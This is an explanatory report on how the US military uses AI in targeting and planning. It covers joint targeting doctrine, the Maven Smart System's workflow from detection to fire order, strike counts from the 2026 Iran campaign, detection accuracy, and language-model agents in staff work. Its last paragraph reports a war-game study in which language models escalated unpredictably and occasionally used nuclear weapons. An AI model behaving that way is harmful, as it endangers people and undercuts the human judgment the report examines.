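# AI in US military decision-making: who decides first and who decides last

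## Where decisions are made between detecting a target and striking it

The US armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) at several stages before a strike. Software identifies vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite imagery, proposes some of them as targets, drafts plans and sends those plans to officers for approval. Military leaders have said repeatedly that a human still makes the final decision. But that decision follows many smaller ones, which different people make over anything from minutes to years, and software now helps make some of them.

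The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks for the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. Task & Purpose also confirmed a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer of the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). According to Stanley, US forces in the 2026 operations against Iran used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. That is roughly one target every three minutes, but the average doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target, since many people work in parallel and staff may have prepared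 much of the list before the fighting began.

The two decisions that matter most here are the first, which sets which candidates or options reach the person who must choose, and the last, after which the action goes ahead unless someone intervenes. A program "decides" only in the sense that its output determines one of them, and it can make the first decision while a person still makes the last.

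### Software that advises and weapons that act

A decision-support system gathers data and proposes or ranks options, and a person authorises action. US policy (Department of Defense Directive 3000.09) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. People often call both "military AI". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Saying "AI"* because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another.

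Militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s. The early ones used complex decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Wood and colleagues describe where these systems fit in the observe-orient-decide-act loop, Colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making. The software sifts raw intelligence and builds a picture of the situation (observe and orient), then generates and ranks courses of action, which extends into "decide". Palantir's Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled software for targeting and command, is a system of this kind.

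A person is "in the loop" if they must approve each action, and "on the loop" if they supervise and can stop an action that would otherwise proceed. If the person does nothing, a strike goes ahead only if they are on the loop. Both terms describe only the last decision. An officer can be in the loop for a strike and have had no part in choosing the candidate targets shown on the screen.

### Who may authorise what

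US forces fight under combatant commands, most of which cover a region. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East. The head of the command, or a subordinate in charge of a particular operation, acts as joint force commander and commands the air, land, maritime and special operations components. The division of labour in the following table comes from *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual.

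| Person | Work in the chain | What that person may authorise |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Studies the enemy and puts forward possible targets | A proposal only |
| Targeting officer ("targeteer") | Builds the target's file, selects aimpoints, helps match weapons to it | A recommendation only |
| Military lawyer (staff judge advocate) | Reviews targets and weapon assignments for legality | No strike; the lawyer advises and the commander decides |
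| Component commander | Nominates targets and runs the missions | Attacks within the joint force commander's guidance, including changes on the day |
| Joint force commander | Sets objectives, priorities and criteria for identification | Validation of targets and the prioritised strike list, with power to delegate both |
| Combatant commander | Sets the criteria that make a target "sensitive" | Strikes short of those criteria, directly or through a subordinate joint force commander |
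| Secretary of Defense and President | Give strategic guidance and set limits on force | Strikes on sensitive targets |

A sensitive target is one where an attack carries a high risk of civilian harm, diplomatic trouble, environmental damage or public anger.

Rules of engagement apply in every row. These directives set out when, and within what limits, US forces may start or continue combat with forces they meet. The President, the Secretary and operational commanders use them to make sure that a pilot or gun crew follows national policy as well as law. They can be stricter than the law of war. For example, they may forbid a strike on a military objective that is expected to kill some civilians, even though the law permits it when those deaths are not excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage (the principle of proportionality).

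### The joint targeting cycle

Joint doctrine divides targeting into six phases, which may overlap. A newer edition has replaced the 2018 manual, but the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still follows the same cycle.

In phase 1 the joint force commander states objectives and issues guidance on which targets matter most, what counts as identification, and what actions subordinates may take. Most of the selection happens in phase 2, target development. Phase 3 involves matching weapons to the target's weak points and estimating the harm to civilians. In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, and staff assign forces. In phase 5 units plan and carry out their missions. Phase 6 is an assessment of the results, which may lead to another attack on a target.

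In phase 2, possible targets move through a series of lists. An analyst who thinks an object may be worth attacking opens an electronic file on it, and after further research the object moves to a list of candidates. If there is a high risk that staff have misidentified the object, or that it also serves civilians, the commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the agencies' doubts do not bind the commander. The next step is target validation, which checks that the target is lawful, correctly identified and within the commander's guidance. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and embassies are on a separate no-strike list.

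Components then nominate valid targets for a particular period, often the one covered by a single daily air tasking order, and staff rank them. The list may contain more targets than the available aircraft can attack, so staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line does not guarantee that a target above it will be attacked or that one below it will be left alone.

The doctrine uses "nomination" for two steps, first when an object enters the process and again when a valid target competes for a place in the next period's strikes. Arguments about AI mostly concern nomination in the first sense, which is the proposal that an object or person go forward for validation and possible attack. The distinction matters because software that ranks valid targets works on objects that staff have already checked, while software that proposes new targets works on objects they have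 not.

Deliberate targeting is the full passage through the lists. Commands keep databases of targets for their war plans, so a bunker may have had a file for years before hostilities. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones. Planners can schedule attacks on many mobile targets, and a bridge scheduled for destruction at a set hour may become urgent because enemy troops reach it early.

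Formally, the same intelligence standards apply to deliberate and dynamic targets, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail when they attack it. A target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, so when time is short, more depends on the judgment of what is enough.

### A truck beside a building

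Dynamic targeting has its own six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. An invented case shows what people decide at each.

In the **find** step, a collection manager decides what to look at and sends a drone to circle the edge of a town. The drone's camera picks up a flatbed truck with a long covered load, parked fifteen metres from a two-storey building. An analyst or detection software marks the truck. Staff can then discard it, keep watching, pass it to the deliberate targeting process, match it to a target they had planned for, or pursue it at once. If software does the marking and an analyst reviews only the marks, the software makes the first decision about the truck, and any truck it misses never gets a target file, a legal review or an estimate of harm.

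**Fix.** Staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish exactly where it is and what it is. Its load could be a missile or drainage pipe. Doctrine requires positive identification from visual recognition, electronic signals or other physical evidence, and an estimate of how long the truck will stay.

In the **track** step, someone must keep a sensor on the truck, which means taking it off something else. If the drone loses the truck behind a warehouse, the staff will probably have to fix its location again.

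In the "target" step, operations staff validate the proposed target with advice from a lawyer. Legally, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile launcher easily meets this test. A building is harder to classify because it can become a military objective if enemy troops occupy it and may stop being one if they leave. Unless there is evidence of military use, the staff have to count the building and anyone inside as civilian.

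Trained and certified staff then prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that a particular weapon would do to nearby civilians and civilian property. The Joint Targeting School (2026) uses a casualty estimation worksheet and reference tables of "collateral effects radii" in its course for estimators. For the truck, an estimator would want to know whether the building falls inside the radius for each available weapon and how many people are likely to be in it at that hour. According to Defense Daily, planners compare weapons to recommend ways of reducing the damage, so they might suggest a smaller warhead. The estimate depends on what staff believe about who is inside the building, and the calculation does not correct a mistaken belief.

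The estimate of civilian casualties helps to determine who decides whether to strike. If the expected harm to the people beside the truck exceeds the command's criteria for a sensitive target, the decision goes up to the Secretary or the President. Otherwise the commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, picks an option and approves it. The estimate does not settle the decision itself. US commands used numerical cut-off values for expected civilian casualties during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, but the Pentagon removed these from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reported. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that year that no purely mechanistic or numeric process would determine whether to authorise a strike.

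In the engage step, a controller passes the order to an aircraft. The crew keep checking the truck's identification, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the truck is no longer a lawful target. So the crew may make the last decision, rather than the commander who approved the strike. If nobody can recall the weapon, the last decision is made when it is released.

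In the assessment stage, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack, depending on the target's priority and the weapons left.

The same people can carry out all of these steps. The Joint Chiefs describe aircraft that carry both sensors and weapons and can complete every step from find to assess, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". This shortened process predates the current generation of AI.

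### Three meanings of "first" and "last"

So far, "first" and "last" have referred to the order of steps within a workflow. When officers talk about deciding first, they often mean completing the whole loop before the opponent completes its own. The words can also refer to authority, since somebody writes the rules before any target appears and somebody has the power to overrule everyone else afterwards.

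*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, by three Air Force officers (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021), divides a decision into four steps: listing the alternatives, defining the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and putting a value on it. It proposes that machines take the first three steps, with occasional human input, and that commanders keep the fourth. A commander might give sinking an enemy aircraft carrier 1,000 points and losing a friendly fighter minus 500. Sinking two carriers and losing two fighters then scores the same as sinking one carrier and losing none, so the points are wrong if the commander prefers one outcome to the other.

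DeWees and colleagues add that commanders can set these values in advance, so that systems can act at machine speed when necessary. The human still has the highest authority, but the machine takes the last step in the workflow, whereas usually software proposes and a person approves. DeWees and colleagues justify this by arguing that China and Russia are using machine learning to decide faster. The weak point is the list of alternatives, because a commander can assign a value to every option the machine offers and still never see one that it left out.

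Time-sensitive targets need an immediate response because they threaten friendly forces or offer a fleeting opportunity, and the doctrine for them already trades among the three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise staffs to settle as much as possible beforehand and to give authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct line to the crew. If the joint force commander had put mobile missile launchers on the time-sensitive list a week earlier, the decision to strike the truck beside the building would have passed through a much shorter chain. The commander might have been asleep when the order went out, but would already have decided how much risk to the people in the building was acceptable.

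## How the Maven Smart System carries a target from data to approval

The US military started Project Maven because its drones filmed more than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel who arrived at the Pentagon in 2016, wanted AI to search the footage, and a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model for a demonstration. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017 and wanted working software in the field by the end of the year.

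The team met the deadline, but special operators in Somalia thought the software was useless and disconnected it. They later found some value in it with a contractor's help. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, whose data software Cukor had helped bring to US forces in Afghanistan, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. By May 2022 the corps was using it to send Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, sending 267 on the busiest day.

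"Maven" now refers to two things, as Matt Mande and Gregory Allen explain in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Project Maven is the wider program, which also produces detection algorithms. The Maven Smart System is the software in which people see those detections and act on them. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the software a program of record, a formally approved acquisition with a place in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of the fiscal year. He also put it under the Chief Digital and AI Office, which has been called the Super Intelligence Office since November, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

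In *Multi-Domain AI*, a talk at a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, who heads that office, said the team had at first wrongly assumed that it only needed to get AI into soldiers' hands. Then, at an exercise with the XVIII Airborne Corps, the team saw an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides. The model might find a vehicle at once, but people still had to move the detection by hand from one system to the next. So the team began working on that process, and Maven, originally a tool for finding objects, came to also send detections to the person who approves a strike and then to the unit that fires.

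### From sensor feed to fire order

Public knowledge of the individual steps comes mostly from demonstrations like Stanley's and from researchers who have watched soldiers train with the software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the fullest account of the training. Demonstrations show what a user can do more reliably than what usually happens in a command post. They are still detailed enough to follow the invented truck from the previous section, parked with its covered load beside a two-storey building.

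Before the truck can appear on a screen, someone has to connect a sensor to the system. Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, according to Manson's reporting, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The sources include drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The software makes them compatible and adds them to a continually updated store. Cukor recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. People still choose the feeds, and they can add more during a war. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that the office had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

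A computer-vision model then draws a labeled yellow box around the truck in the drone's video. An analyst confirms or rejects the label, and the software makes this quick. One officer described the work to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Approving labels that way may be reasonable for a hundred obvious tanks, but it would be worrying for a hundred covered trucks. The model can also detect things that people miss. Kraus recounts a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

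The box goes onto a shared map. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, from deeplearning.ai, describes a version that outlines possible targets in yellow and uses blue for friendly troops and places that must not be hit, such as schools and hospitals. Users can switch layers of data on and off. The building beside the truck presumably has a blue outline only if somebody has entered it as a protected site, so the map is only as reliable as the no-strike list. A missing outline could mean that staff checked the building and found military use, or that nobody has checked it.

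If the analyst thinks the truck is worth pursuing, nominating it takes a few clicks. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley said on stage, and the detection became an entry in a targeting workflow. This is nomination in the doctrine's first sense, the point at which an object enters the process. The entry then moves across a board where each column represents a different kind of decision. The board records that the truck is a candidate and how far it has progressed. Staff still have to do the research that should happen between columns, such as working out whether the truck is carrying a missile or drainage pipe, and the demonstration did not show how long that takes.

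Next the software proposes aircraft or other assets that could attack the truck and ranks them. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compared the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, and then one of them picked an option. CSIS gives these three factors only as examples, so the ranking may use others. But all three concern getting a weapon to the truck, not the people in the building. The estimate of civilian harm has to come from somewhere else, and to weigh the two together, a commander would need to see it next to the ranking.

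The software then routes the request up the chain of command for approval, restricting what each user can see and do according to their role and clearance. In a real command, different people handle the steps from clicking on the box to ordering the strike, although one operator seems to do everything in a demonstration. The software's permissions are one of the things that keep those steps separate. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET report by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), says that users of systems of this kind can design workflows in which steps run in parallel or strictly in sequence. So whoever sets up the board could decide whether the lawyer sees the truck before the commander does or at the same time.

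Once a person approves, the software sends the target's details and a fire order to an artillery unit through the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns and rockets. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a common source of error but probably also means that one fewer person reads them.

After the strike, users watch the result through the same sensors, and analysts judge the damage. The system can store these battle damage assessments, the only stored record that Probasco names. Anyone investigating a mistaken strike on the truck would also want to know which labels the analyst rejected that day, how long the approving officer had the entry open, and what the second-ranked option was. The software could easily log all of this, since every step is a click. Neither Probasco nor CSIS describes such a log, but this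 is weak evidence that none exists, because Probasco deliberately left out operational details while the system was in use.

### A growing number of users and uses

In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran part of the program, said Maven had 20,000 active users. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference in September 2026 that about 50,000 people had used Maven in January and that the figure had passed 100,000 since the war with Iran began (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level since 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In the May statement, Stanley wrote of scaling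 AI-enabled warfare to more than three million users across the department.

Many of these people will never nominate a target. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that by September 2026 the department was also using the software for logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budget data, and that its use was spreading to modelling, simulation and tracking where forces are. Stanley said the software had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The war created some of this demand. Stanley said the war had shown that the department needed a better view of its munitions stocks, and asked whether its supply chains could support months or years of fighting at the same rate.

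Supply data affects the list of options for a strike. A launcher that has run out of missiles shouldn't be ranked first for a target, but the software can only account for this if the unit has reported it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Army's supply status reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. They propose adding better reports to the Maven Smart System so that it could keep a draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review. They expect getting the data to be harder than writing the software, because units keep much of it in spreadsheets and slides in their own formats.

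### Twenty people and two thousand

Advocates quote staffing figures more often than any other measurement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a cell of more than 2,000 people, reputed to be the most efficient in US military history, handled time-critical targets. Probasco reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps had shown it could match that cell's performance with about 20 people.

This result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The CSET team attended one development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors until February 2024. CSIS attributes the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. They credit the analysis jointly to CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Cukor had brought the laboratory in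 from 2018 to help create a platform for Maven, so it was not a complete outsider.

A hundredfold reduction in staff would still be large even if the method of comparison were somewhat flawed. But it counts only the targeting cell, which had outside help. At least 21 software and AI companies took part in building the system, and their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. Probasco also doesn't report how often either the 20 people or the 2,000 identified targets correctly. A practice range lacks most of what makes identification hard, such as civilians living next to a target.

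Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. Divided evenly among 20 people, that would be 50 decisions each, or 72 seconds per decision. That would be enough time to reject a farm tractor but not to find out who is in a building, so the goal makes sense only if most of the work on difficult targets is done beforehand or if those targets are removed from the queue.

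### The tempo of Operation Epic Fury

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, was the first large test of the system by US forces in their own war. Officials and reporters have published several counts, which are not equally authoritative. Some of the press figures come from Manson, who discussed them in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026).

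| Count | Source | Kind of evidence | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS; Bateman and Manson | Think tank and press | 1,000 |
| 2,000 targets, with over 2,000 munitions, within 96 hours | Stanley, in a declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed | Sworn | 500 |
| 7,800 targets by late March | Bateman and Manson, citing Central Command | Press report of an official count | Not given |
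| Upwards of 13,000 targets "in just weeks" | Stanley, May 2026 | Official written statement | Not given |
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Stanley in September, quoted by Harper | Official remarks | 342 |

The averages fall over longer periods, as they would if staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. If so, the first day's count is a poor measure of how fast the software can help people find new targets. The later average may be better, but it also depends on how many aircraft and weapons were available and how many targets were left.

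It isn't clear what Maven contributed to each strike either. Stanley wrote that the office's systems "enabled" the 13,000 strikes, and CSIS wrote that the Maven Smart System helped with the first 1,000. Those words could describe a strike on a target that a model found in that morning's drone video, or one on a bunker that analysts had known about for ten years, with Maven used only to assign an aircraft. The machine is involved in the first decision only in the former case, but the published totals combine the two. Mande and Allen call the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system, but they do not give the earlier number.

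In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Those models included Anthropic's Claude, which the administration has since ordered agencies to stop using. In the counts above, US forces never averaged close to 5,000 strikes a day, so the limit on strikes was probably something other than the system's processing capacity, perhaps aircraft, weapons, worthwhile targets or human review.

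Claims about time have the same problem, because they describe different parts of the process. In one written statement to Congress, Stanley said the systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. Both could be true if the first refers to one step and the second to the whole process. On stage in March, Stanley said the sequence in the demonstration used to take hours. C4ISRNET reported an Army officer's claim that passing a target now takes under a minute.

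How long an air strike takes depends heavily on where the count starts and stops. Planned sorties go through the joint air tasking cycle, which matches each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, tankers and escorts. By doctrine, the cycle takes 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at the Air Force's newer digital tools and found none that appeared to manage the whole cycle with AI. A few alert aircraft can respond faster, but only to a limited number of targets. If these timelines held over Iran, a planned strike still took days to prepare, even if one step took "seconds". Staff could have used part of those days to check the target, though they may not have.

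None of these numbers measures accuracy, because a strike on the wrong truck or a decoy counts the same as a strike on the right truck. The 13,000 targets could include 130 mistakes if one in a hundred was wrong, or 650 if one in twenty was. The totals also leave out the candidates that people rejected. That number would be useful because the approval queue works very differently if officers turn down a third of the entries than if they turn down almost none.

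### How accurate are the detections?

The published accuracy figures are old and hard to compare. In the first combat trials, late in 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, this rose to around 80 percent, according to a Defense One report that UAS Vision republished. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the trials used video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones in the Middle East. In Manson's account of the early deployment in Somalia, however, more than half of the detections were wrong.

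These results can be consistent, because "accuracy" can mean different things. One measure is the share of real objects that a model finds (recall), and another is the share of its detections that are correct (precision). Suppose 1,000 trucks drive past the camera and ten carry missiles. A model that classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly will find nine of the ten launchers, but it will also flag 99 of the 990 other trucks. Only nine of its 108 flags will be right, so a model that is "90 percent accurate" is wrong eleven times out of twelve when it flags a launcher. Analysts can discard the false alarms if they have time, but checking the flags will not reveal the tenth launcher, because the model did not flag it. The press reports of Maven's results do not separate the two kinds of error.

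In later tests that Bloomberg reported, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The training images came largely from deserts, and performance fell in other terrain, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. The developers have updated the models many times since, so 60 percent is not a reliable estimate for 2026, but the results still show that the software's accuracy can depend on where it is used.

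The developers faced that problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the algorithms were not adapted to snow or to the tanks they now had to find. The team collected more satellite images, trained on the long columns of vehicles heading for Kyiv, and got companies to improve the models overnight, Manson told Bateman. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed a similar drop in performance when the weather changed and worked with the developers to fix it. Sometimes they switched a degraded algorithm off. Those soldiers knew the system well and had its engineers with them, but a new user among 100,000 may not notice that a model has got worse, particularly if the boxes look the same.

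Stanley told Congress that advanced AI can sift through large datasets faster than an analyst working alone, and often more accurately, but the statement includes no error rates to support the claim about accuracy. The program hired a contractor, the MORSE Corporation, to evaluate the software continuously as the XVIII Airborne Corps developed it, but Probasco does not report the results. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the project in 2022 and praised its contract management, but that praise did not concern the software's accuracy.

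The government probably holds much of the information that would settle the question. Kraus writes that the program has been exempt from reporters' freedom of information requests for years, and its budget is classified. Manson wants the military to publish concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable, along with its decisions about when not to rely on AI. In November 2026 Vincent reported that experts were urging the renamed Super Intelligence Office to share more with the public, as its predecessor had done.

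## Language models and AI agents in planning and staff work

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text in reply to text. It can write a paragraph about why a truck matters, whereas detection software can only label the truck. Headquarters staff spend much of their day reading reports and writing documents, and a language model can do some version of most of that work.

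The simplest use is summarising, for example turning two hundred overnight intelligence reports into one page. Answering questions is harder because last night's reports were not in the model's training data. Search software usually finds a few relevant passages in the stored reports and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. An officer who doubts a sentence can open the report behind it, but can't tell from the answer whether the search missed a relevant report.

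Models can also draft and rank courses of action (alternative ways of carrying out a mission). Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe outputs that differ by reader. A logistics planner would see which units are likely to run short of ammunition, while a combatant commander would see unusual enemy behaviour, a risk assessment and suggested responses.

An AI agent chains such tasks together. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how a language model breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as searches and databases to carry them out, checks the results and repeats the sequence until it reaches the goal. In one of the paper's examples, a commander thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks which one. The agent searches all the sensor data and finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing. Programmers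 of older systems had to anticipate such a goal before deployment.

### What a model can draft before the commander sees anything

Joint headquarters plan in seven steps, and the Army's military decision-making process is nearly the same. Current models can write a first draft of everything in the middle column of the table below. The commands have not published how often they use models to do this.

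| Step | Drafts a model can write | The commander's usual part |
|---|---|---|
| Planning initiation | Summary of the order from above, timetable for the staff | Gives initial guidance |
| Mission analysis | Lists of tasks, facts, assumptions and limits; estimate of the enemy; proposed mission statement | Hears a briefing, approves the mission statement, gives more guidance |
| Course of action development | Several options, with forces and timings | May add or drop options |
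| Analysis and war-gaming | Likely enemy reactions, record of moves and losses | Sees the results |
| Comparison | Scores, a ranking and a recommendation | Hears the recommendation |
| Approval | Briefing slides and a decision statement | Chooses, changes or rejects an option |
| Plan or order development | The order and its annexes | Signs |

Mission analysis probably deserves the most attention, because every later step depends on its assumptions. Suppose the commander has orders to stop missile trucks, and a model drafts the assumption that launchers move only at night. If no planner questions this, the drones fly only after dark, and no camera films the covered truck from the earlier example when it parks beside its two-storey building at noon. The first decision about that truck was then a line in a planning document, written weeks before any detection software could have run.

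In war-gaming, staff play out how the enemy might respond to each option. A language model can play the enemy quickly and many times over, but that does not make the results good predictions. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, by the Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025), cites a 1988 congressional publication about an earlier mathematical model of combat. The publication warned that no such model could quantify leadership, morale or tactical competence. Gallitelli also describes how US units in the Vietnam War exaggerated enemy deaths because their superiors measured progress by body count. According to a later history, only 2 percent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure. A model that is trained on such figures, or uses them in planning, will reproduce the exaggeration.

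Staffs often compare options with scores and weights. Suppose option A scores 3 for speed and 1 for avoiding civilian harm, while option B scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, they tie at 4. Doubling the weight on speed gives A 7 points and B 5, and doubling the weight on civilian harm reverses the result. If a model proposes the weights along with the scores, a commander who hears only the recommendation won't know how much it depended on the weights.

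### GenAI.mil and its agent-building tool

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, mostly for office work. The platform already offered Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 officials announced that they were adding Grok and ChatGPT (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The military version of ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

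Use of generative AI in the department has grown quickly. James Mazol, the deputy undersecretary, said roughly 80,000 people there were using it when the second Trump administration began. Stanley told Congress in May 2026 that GenAI.mil had over 1.2 million users, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly 1.7 million at the start of July. On 22 September, Mazol also gave a figure of 1.7 million and estimated that half a million of those users used generative AI almost every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published that same week, gave a one-week count higher than Mazol's total for the platform's whole existence. Mazol may have been using the July count.

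GenAI.mil's Agent Factory lets staff build agents for their own jobs. An official said in April that staff had created 100,000 agents, while Stanley said in May that over 60,000 had been deployed. Both figures could be right if many agents were never deployed. Stanley's examples were agents that search the US Code to meet legislative requirements and agents that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. The second kind could inform a strike, even though the platform is presented as an office tool, because a planner could ask one whether a building beside a target is protected. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), officials have also described using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress. Congress relies on such reports to oversee the department.

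Real war plans are classified, so staff can't put them into a tool cleared only for unclassified work. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, which have tighter restrictions. Operational staff also get language models outside GenAI.mil, through the Maven Smart System, which had them before this expansion.

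### Agents at the combatant commands

The department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Indo-Pacific Command co-leads one of its projects, Agent Network, and Stanley's office provides technical expertise and funding. Stanley's statement in May did not give the number of agents in the project or list the decisions they would support. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described a tool that would bring agents directly into the choice of targets, and reported continuing concerns about who governs the agents.

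European Command worked with Stanley's office to turn the Maven Smart System into the Decision Advantage Environment, which replaces the command's older shared map of operations. In May the two were developing a follow-on initiative, "Agentic Warfighting CCMD" (combatant command), to help with decisions and automate processes. By December the command had more than 1,000 agents for staff work, mission planning and operational tasks, according to 商傳媒's *美軍歐洲司令部部署逾千個AI代理 加速參謀作業與作戰決策* (2026), a Taiwanese report that relays The Defense Post's account of a speech by Major General Russell Driggers. Humans at the command still judge the direction of events, challenge assumptions and decide whether to act. They can do this well only if the agents' drafts include the assumptions behind them.

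Other commands are building tools for narrower jobs. During the Iran war, technical experts working beside Transportation Command's operators prototyped dozens of apps, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made of agents, but this plan is still some way from a working team.

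### Experiments in planning and war games

Thunderforge, a Defense Innovation Unit program, brings AI agents into planning at the Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a Breaking Defense item, reports that planning teams in an independent test completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary does not name the tester or give the number of teams, and the item promotes an e-book by Scale AI, the program's main contractor. The result is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in November that early results in the services had sometimes fallen short of the hype.

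The Air Force has run a more direct comparison in its DASH experiments, which give human teams and AI tools the same battle-management problems. In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude said the software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. He also said that not all of the software's options were viable. For a later round, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human ones. The tools were not necessarily language models, and a typical tool may have done worse than the best one. The later result is still some evidence that faster plans need not be worse.

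Language models have a longer record in war games. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each one control all eight countries in a simulation. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced those five, so the study is better read as a reason to test current models than as a description of how they behave.

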